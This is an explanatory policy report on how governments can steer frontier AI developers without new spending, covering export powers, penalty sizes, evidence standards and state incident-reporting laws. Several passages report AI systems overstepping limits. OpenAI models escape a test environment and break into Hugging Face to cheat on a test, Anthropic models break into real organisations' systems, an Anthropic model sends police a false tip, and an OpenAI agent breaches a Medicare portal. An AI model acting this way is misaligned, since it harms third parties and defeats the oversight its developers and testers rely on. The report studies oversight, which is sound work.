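# How governments can steer frontier AI developers without new spending

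## What counts as a non-fiscal lever, and whom it is meant to move

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. There are only a handful, most of them in the United States and China, and they fund this work largely with private money. Governments still want a say in how these companies test, secure and release their models, partly because a failure can hurt people who never bought the product. A lever is any government action that changes what is worthwhile or lawful for a developer to do. Fiscal levers work by paying or taxing. Non-fiscal levers need no new grant, subsidy, tax credit or prize fund. Examples include laws that require companies to report accidents, testing agreements, clauses in government contracts, refused export licences and medals.

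### The developers and their money

The leading American developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI, which is owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that all five signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, alongside the chipmaker Nvidia. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. Legislators who want to reach only the largest companies usually set thresholds for revenue and for compute, the processing power used in training. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a bipartisan draft bill that set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a briefing for company lawyers by the law firm Spencer Fane.

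Developers earn money by selling access to their models, through subscriptions for individuals and usage fees for businesses. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to inspect because its accounts became public when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the filing that about 11,900 businesses each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Its largest expense is compute, on which it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when sales were $11.6 billion.

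Investors supply the rest, in amounts that few public budgets could match. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 and a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September. Google can draw on profits from its other businesses, but it also announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*, counts about $700 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

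A subsidy buys little influence next to these sums. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic's November share sale raised four times that federal total. A grant of $100 million, large by the standards of research funding, would equal about thirteen hours of the company's revenue in the third quarter. China is a partial exception. Stanford HAI reports that state-backed funds there put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so Chinese officials may get more influence from money than American or European ones do.

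Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that subsidies can influence even rich companies. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered tax credits to pharmaceutical firms that already had plenty of capital, and hundreds of drugs for rare diseases followed. In Arbel's view, the credit changed where the firms spent their next dollar. AI safety research has a similar allocation problem. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, then gave the team 1% to 2%. A credit might well change how a company divides its next batch of chips, provided that officials can tell safety research from ordinary product work, which Arbel concedes is hard. It is much less likely to persuade a developer to delay a release or give access to trade secrets, because it would have to make up for whatever the developer would lose to its rivals.

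Developers cannot easily buy permission to sell, a steady supply of chips, customers' trust or freedom from ruinous lawsuits, and their spending commitments make them more sensitive to all four. Tully counted $630 billion of compute contracts in Anthropic's filing, 70% of which the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total nearer $800 billion. A company with bills that large needs to keep its products on sale. When a US export order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the government's power to shut the company down as a risk for investors.

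Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow its work unless the whole industry does. If that reading is right, a government that binds all competing developers at once can get a slowdown that no single developer would agree to alone.

### Where the line falls

Non-fiscal levers include rules, permissions, purchases an agency had already planned, legal protection and public recognition, while taxes, grants, tax credits, cash prizes and subsidised computing time are fiscal. The test is whether a measure needs new public money or forgone revenue to work. A tax credit counts as spending because it reduces what the treasury collects, even though the treasury writes no cheque.

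Arbel groups tax credits, government purchasing and public honours together as rewards, but only some of these rewards are non-fiscal. An agency that already needs an AI system can favour a supplier with verified safety practices. That preference is a non-fiscal lever because the agency would have spent the money anyway. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, also used federal purchasing, but it was fiscal because it required large amounts of new money. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US government has given to well-run organisations since the late 1980s, is non-fiscal because winners get no cash.

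Redirected money is harder to classify. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support work on AI tools for finding software flaws. Such grants need no new appropriation, but they are still a fiscal lever because they influence recipients by paying them, and other applicants go without. Fines raise money, as taxes do, but they are a non-fiscal lever because they exist to enforce rules, and a company that follows the rules pays nothing.

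### Who pays when the treasury does not

Policies that require no new spending still burden agency staff, companies and their customers, or the people whom a model harms.

Executive Order 14409 shows how staff costs arise. It gave the Treasury and the national security agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary programme for early government access. The order provided no money for this work, which was to proceed "subject to the availability of appropriations", though it did assign the cost of its own publication to the Department of War. Agencies therefore have to take skilled testers off other duties or pay for them from budgets that Congress has already approved. According to Spencer Fane, the August 1 deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. That does not prove a shortage of people, but an unfunded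 task competes with everything else an agency does.

Companies initially bear the costs of compliance, such as tests, auditors, lawyers, record-keeping and delayed sales, but they usually pass some of them on. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that developers pay first for preventive rules and then typically pass the expense on to consumers. The law firm Spencer Fane already advises businesses that use AI to specify in their contracts who pays for safeguards that a government imposes on the supplier.

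The remaining cost falls on victims and is easy to miss because it appears in nobody's budget. Where the law relies on compensation after the event, victims bear the loss first and must then pursue a claim that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. The primer points to people who cannot afford lawyers, and to groups whose members each suffer too little to justify a lawsuit. Businesses can also bear the loss first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and began containing it before they knew who was responsible. A law that shields developers from such claims would cost the treasury nothing and save developers money, but it would leave the injured parties to bear their own losses.

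### Seven kinds of lever

Informing means making developers publish or report what they know. Customers, investors and officials can then act on the information, and a company that expects scrutiny has a reason to behave better beforehand. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for violations.

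Agreeing means obtaining a voluntary promise from developers, who give one to earn goodwill, get official help with a problem or head off a stricter law. The September accord is such a promise. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Standardising means getting an expert body to write down good practice, for example how to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A standard has little force until a law, contract, insurer or court refers to it.

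Governments can use their purchasing as a lever by putting conditions into contracts. A developer that wants the sale accepts the terms, and may find it cheaper to change the product for every customer than to keep a separate version for the government.

Shielding means promising less legal liability to developers that meet stated conditions. Lawyers call this a safe harbor. It attracts companies only to the extent that they fear lawsuits.

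Withholding means refusing or delaying something the developer needs, such as an export licence, chips or permission to build a data centre. It can put severe pressure on a developer quickly, but it also encourages leakage, in which activity moves to developers or countries that the measure does not reach. In August 2026, five US senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models were pushing customers towards Chinese ones.

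Rewarding means offering something valuable other than cash, such as an award, a public ranking, quicker official approval or access to government data. Developers compete for staff and reputation, and a distinction that rivals lack can help with both.

These measures also differ in timing, which *Mapping AI Policy* treats as a basic choice. Testing before release aims to prevent harm, while incident reports and lawsuits come after harm occurs, although the threat of a lawsuit also makes companies careful in advance. Prevention is more valuable where harm is quick or irreversible. But it requires officials to predict the harm, and a general-purpose technology has so many uses that a rule based on a guess can easily cover too much.

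### The legal terms and the public bodies

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can impose duties on private companies and stays in force until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, based on powers that the Constitution or a statute already grants. A later president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with President Joe Biden's order on oversight of advanced AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Companies and newspapers can still use the old term. Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law, which would make it much harder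 for a successor to drop.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. An injured person who sues for it must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the damage by doing so. Judges and juries ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, so, as Arbel argues, safety practices that begin as voluntary can later become the standard in court.

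An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item abroad. Under US rules, sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a named item needs a licence, without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

| Where | Body | Role towards developers |
|---|---|---|
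| US | Congress and state legislatures | Pass statutes; California and New York already have frontier AI laws |
| US | Commerce Department | Its Bureau of Industry and Security handles export licences. Its standards institute, NIST, houses CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models |
| US | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 |
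| US | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure |
| US | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | The White House budget office; guides how agencies buy and use AI |
| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices |
| EU | European Commission, through its AI Office | Supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act |
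| EU | CEN and CENELEC | Private standards bodies that write European technical standards to support the AI Act |
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models with developers' cooperation; cannot block a release |
| UK | Existing regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority | Apply general law to AI within their own fields |

### What governments ask of developers

Governments have come to want much the same few things from frontier AI developers. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect them from theft, above all by foreign states. They want honest reports when something goes wrong, as the California and New York statutes require. They want people to stay in control of the systems, so the signatories of the September accord agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Finally,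 each government wants its own country's industry to lead, or at least not to fall behind. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that Executive Order 14409 describes AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and the two descriptions call for different policies.

The making of that order shows the conflict. Its testing programme lets the government examine a powerful model before outsiders get it. More time gives examiners a better chance of finding a dangerous flaw, but it also delays the launch, as industry representatives had argued, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the draft, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the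 way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed twelve days later, without a ceremony, gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Developers may decline to take part, and the order rules out using the programme to create a mandatory licence.

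## Choosing a lever: the behaviour, the legal power and the size of the pressure

Officials can make a sounder choice by starting with the behaviour they want to change, rather than with a familiar instrument. They first identify that behaviour and why the company does not already behave that way. They then find a legal power that covers it, compare the pressure with the size of the company, and check how strong the evidence is that similar pressure has worked before.

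### Step 1: the behaviour and its cause

"Be safer" is too vague to enforce, because nobody could prove whether a company had complied. "Give outside testers each new model 30 days before release" is precise enough, because anyone with the records can check the dates. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful test for vagueness. Under this test, any answer from an AI company should contain a responsible person's name, a date and a number that an outsider can measure. It should also identify a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has done so.

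It is harder to work out why the company isn't already doing what the government wants. It may simply lack knowledge. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic behind the Hugging Face break-in as early as May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The threat of a fine would probably not have helped them understand it sooner, but news from another company might have. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Shared incident reports can address a lack of knowledge, as can testing by government staff who know more about hostile hackers than a company can.

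A company may also know the danger and go ahead because other people would bear most of the loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while everyone else bears the rest of the risk without compensation. Giving the company more information will not help here, but penalties, lawsuits and refused permissions can, because they shift some of the loss back to the company that creates the risk. A shield from lawsuits makes the problem worse unless its conditions require more care than the lawsuits would have.

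Fear of rivals is a different obstacle. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Neither offered to slow down alone. As Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, a company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. A government can bind every developer by law, or it can broker an agreement that takes effect only when a set number have signed, as many treaties do.

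Finally, a company may be willing to test its models but have no agreed method for doing so. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found no common standard for measuring how much an AI model adds to what a person could do unaided. If a government demands tests before a method is agreed, each company will submit whichever tests it prefers. Standards address this problem, but they will not persuade an unwilling company to test.

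A company's behaviour can have several causes at once. Officials can separate them by asking what the company would do if one obstacle disappeared. If it would comply as long as its rivals had to, the obstacle is competition. If it would still refuse, it probably gains from leaving others to bear the risk.

### Step 2: the legal power

A president's orders need an existing legal power behind them, so the first place to look is current law. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the statutes that might apply and concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, training and release would need a new law, but that existing law could supply some of the parts.

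Export rules were among the most promising levers, because they cover software and data as well as physical goods. Bullock and colleagues thought the government would probably use them further. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did so, ordering Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both models offline for all users.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president demand information from companies for national defence, by subpoena if necessary. Biden used it to make developers report safety test results. It also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust law, so it is one of the few existing powers that could help companies slow down together. Congress must keep renewing the act, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so anyone planning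 to use it should first check whether it is in force. Presidents can also attach conditions to federal contracts. Bullock and colleagues doubted that the Federal Trade Commission would ever use its consumer protection powers to license models.

Borrowed powers are open to objection. Critics of Biden's order argued that a law about producing goods gave no authority to restrict them. Anthropic complained in June that the directive did not specify the security concern, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. Only Congress can create such a process. Congress would also have to act to make pre-release testing compulsory for every developer, set one national liability rule, or expressly override state laws.

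States have general authority to legislate for the safety of their residents. They can require disclosure, impose penalties and change the rules of negligence, which is mostly state law. They cannot control exports. Companies may also challenge compulsory disclosure as a violation of their constitutional right to free speech. Congress can replace state law with weaker federal law. Bommasani and colleagues note that mild federal regulation of cigarettes blocked tougher state action.

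The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also consider other features, such as the number of business users.

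In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can also fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking general consumer law, a higher maximum than the AI Act sets for model developers. A new duty aimed specifically at frontier developers would need an Act of Parliament.

### Step 3: the pressure

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is roughly $137 million a day. The table compares four kinds of pressure with this revenue.

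| Pressure | Amount | Share of a year's revenue | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum penalty under California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| Loss of a defence contract at its ceiling | $200 million | 0.4% | 35 hours |
| Maximum EU fine for a model developer | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| 19 days without sales | $2.6 billion | 5.2% | 19 days |

California's $1 million penalty is the maximum for each violation, but even ten maximum penalties would total less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend, and it may spend less. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department had a $200 million ceiling over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year.

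The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Using the previous year's turnover lowers the maximum relative to current sales for a fast-growing company like Anthropic. Its sales grew about thirteenfold in a year, so 3 percent of the earlier figure is only 0.23 percent of the later one.

The 19 days are counted from June 12, 2026, when access to two Anthropic models was interrupted. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access began to return on July 1. Anthropic did not lose all its sales during that time because its other models stayed available, as Outlook Business noted. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) added that the suspended models were expensive to run, so lost revenue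 was not the same as lost profit. The last row of the table is therefore an upper limit.

The fixed sums would matter even less to Anthropic than to OpenAI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it takes in $1 million in under eight minutes. It also had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's account of its share filing. None of the four sums threatens the company's survival.

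Officials also have to compare a penalty with the cost of complying and consider how likely it is to be imposed. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to a company's sales of $50 billion a year. Holding the model back for 30 days would cost about $205 million in revenue, so a company that cared only about money would release it and pay a $1 million penalty instead. If the law only requires the company to publish a document that takes a few hundred thousand dollars of staff and legal time, the same penalty is big enough, provided the company expects to be caught. A company that expects regulators to catch one violation in ten will treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of $100,000.

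The table leaves out indirect effects, such as those on a developer's other customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed reputational harm among the possible results of government action. After the June order, Axios expected business customers to become warier of long contracts with any single developer. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 also affected more than the Pentagon's own purchases, because it stopped defence contractors from using the models in government work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic claimed in court that the dispute could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", according to AllMind's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Anthropic had reason to overstate the damage in a lawsuit, but even a fraction of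 that estimate would exceed the contract ceiling.

Investors can also multiply the pressure. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put Anthropic's likely value at about $1.1 trillion. A 1 percent fall would cost shareholders about $11 billion, more than five times the largest EU fine that Anthropic's current sales could produce. FutureSearch judged that the June order barely moved its central estimate but made very bad outcomes more likely, and that most of the damage disappeared once the government lifted the order.

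Small sanctions also carry more weight when a company believes larger ones will follow. A $1 million penalty, for example, has more force if the authority imposing it can later halt sales. Bank supervisors rely on this, sending many warnings for every licence they withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's regulator, which expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

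### Step 4: the evidence

Anthropic predicted that the Pentagon's designation would cost it billions, yet its sales grew enormously. The prediction could still be right, because nobody can observe what the company would have sold without the designation. The same problem affects every claim that a lever worked. Researchers deal with it by comparing the companies, people or places under a measure with similar ones that were not.

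Voluntary measures make a fair comparison difficult because developers choose whether to join. If developers in a testing programme have fewer accidents than those outside it, the programme may have made them more careful, or companies that were already careful may have joined because the tests were little burden to them. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusual company can determine the result.

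Three grades are enough to sort the evidence on the individual levers.

| Grade | What it consists of | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Outcomes under the measure set against those of a similar group without it, ideally with chance deciding who falls where | An estimate of how large the effect is |
| Before-and-after | The same group, earlier and later | The direction of the effect, if nothing else important changed |
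| Case history | A detailed account of one episode | That something can happen, and how |

The grade applies to a particular claim, so an impressive number may support less than it seems to. US road safety officials estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the past four decades. That figure does not measure the effect of the 1968 federal rule that required carmakers to fit belts, since some carmakers would have fitted them anyway and many drivers didn't wear them for years.

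*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* shows both how to argue from history and what limits such arguments have. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. The group that wrote it, led by scholars at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, judged the science of AI testing too immature to settle policy on its own, so it studied earlier moments when regulation might have changed what followed.

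The best-documented case in Bommasani and colleagues' paper is tobacco. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm while their public statements stressed uncertainty, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only that packs warn that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the four largest companies settled with state governments, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The case shows that companies can know about a danger and hide it, which is a good reason to check their claims independently. Bommasani and colleagues also say that stronger warnings would have had more effect on smoking, but they offer no comparison with places that had stronger warnings, so that claim rests on a case history. The case supports lawsuits at least as much as disclosure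 rules, because litigation brought the companies' evidence to light.

Energy is a weaker fit. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues infer that independent assessment could have led to better policy, but they also report that academic projections agreed with the company's. Governments could have learned of the danger from published science, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle to action. Fossil fuel companies and their customers gained from a risk that others would bear, and disclosure alone does not change that.

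The early internet illustrates how hard it is to repair a design after people have built on it. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, and many of the weaknesses remained when the network became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of the missed opportunity to fix them at "millions of dollars annually", but then cite consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure measures the effect of the early design alone. The same open design also helped the network grow, and we can't know whether a more secure internet would have spread as fast. The comparison with AI is also loose because the Defense Department built the first network and could have changed its design directly, whereas private companies build today's frontier models.

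The choice of cases limits all three. Researchers who look for industries that concealed a danger will find them, and a critic could list technologies that early regulation held back. Bommasani and colleagues also include cases in which industries prospered under rules, including pesticides and building codes, and they acknowledge that AI developers may have different motives from tobacco companies. Some reviewers of their draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, which tobacco companies did not.

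Rosenbacke and colleagues examine a wider sample of fifty older checks on power, from football referees to quarantine. They ranked the checks by familiarity to general readers, which favours institutions that survived. They include failures such as Enron's auditor, and they call the old mechanisms "principles, not proof". Three of the researchers also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

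Waiting for controlled comparisons is risky, because a serious accident may happen first. A case history can justify a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse, such as requiring a company to report accidents, but officials should want stronger evidence before adopting one that is expensive or hard to undo.

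## Writing a disclosure and incident-reporting rule

Legislators in three American states have begun by requiring frontier AI developers to publish how they manage the worst risks and to report certain accidents to the state. These rules are cheap and easy to reverse. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

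John Bailey compared the laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks compulsory transparency is the right first step because detailed rules would soon be out of date. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that developers' reports give officials evidence on which to base later rules. One of them has since moved to the California office that receives those reports and another to Anthropic, so the group knows the subject well but has a stake in it.

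A drafter has to decide who must report, what they must report, to whom and how quickly. They must also decide who checks the reports, what the penalty is for a false one, and how employees can raise concerns.

### Who must report, and what

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and carry most of the duties. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows both.

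The revenue test spares small start-ups most of the paperwork. The compute test measures a model's abilities only indirectly, and it becomes less accurate as better training methods let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations. A company that trains a dangerous model with too little compute to meet the test falls outside the law. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

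Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and address catastrophic risks and how they protect their models' weights. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. With each new model, large developers must also publish a shorter report summarising their risk assessments. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents".

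A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it largely decides what the framework promises. A company that promises to run a named test before every release risks a penalty if it skips the test, so lawyers will steer their clients towards vague promises that are hard to break, such as "appropriate" testing. Drafters can limit this by requiring every framework to state specifics such as the tests the company uses, the result that would make it withhold a model and the person who decides.

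In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that large developers must file the quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. It expects "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyses what it receives. The rule could let a developer confirm in one sentence that nothing has changed, and require the full summary only for a new model or a new danger.

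Incident reports can also contain too little detail. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think officials need much more. If a model escaped from a test, that would include how hard the escape was, whether the instructions pushed the model towards it, how the developer noticed and how long the developer took to warn the people affected. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

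### Who receives the report, and how soon

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services sends the governor and legislature a summary, which by statute (CounselStack's copy) must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also keeps other developers from learning from the incidents. New York's reports will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department may pass incident reports on. Arnold and Llerena are puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments, since the federal government is usually best placed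 to act on a threat to national security.

American aviation encourages people to report mistakes frankly and shares the lessons widely. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who report an unintentional violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine such systems in safety-critical industries, treats the reporter's anonymity and the follow-up to a report as separate design choices.

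SB 53 also doesn't require developers to notify organisations harmed by their models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared early findings before completing its investigation.

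The three laws differ most in their deadlines, in outside checks and in how they treat employees.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | For some staff | No | Yes |

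California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Even a very short deadline that began at discovery would have left the false tip on file for about two months. A rule therefore needs to require developers to monitor their models and keep records, in addition to setting a deadline. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that the law specify which data developers must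 preserve.

### Checks, penalties and employees

SB 53 doesn't require an outside check of what developers report. Illinois will be the first state to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI allowed it. GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

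California's SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Only New York's attorney general can enforce that state's RAISE Act, IRMI notes, so an injured person can't sue under it. New York's fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, three times California's maximum, according to Gluck. These fines are trivial for the companies concerned, and a company deciding whether to hide an embarrassing incident would weigh them against a delayed product or a fall in its share price.

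Older laws may therefore deter lying more than the new ones do. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products are. If a developer sells shares to the public, securities law also lets investors sue over false statements and prosecutors bring criminal charges. Drafters could borrow from that law by requiring a named senior executive to sign each report.

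Employees often know about a problem before any official does. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a substantial danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the servers and notices strange traffic may not qualify, although she could easily be the first to see a model escape.

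CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protection that most comparable laws include. New York's general labour law does protect workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety, but a worried engineer shouldn't have to work out which statute covers her. A better clause would protect anyone who works on or around the models, including contractors, and let them report to the authorities without first using the company's own channel.

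### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

California's law is less than a year old, so the evidence has to come from disclosure rules in other fields. Supporters often cite the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report how much they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell about 46 percent between 1988 and 1999.

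That is a before-and-after comparison based on the factories' own numbers, and Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act that decade. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, calculated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts in the 1990s may have come from plants that stopped reporting. A factory just above the reporting threshold can cut its chemical use slightly and no longer have to report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large falls that companies reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the companies' figures also suggested misreporting.

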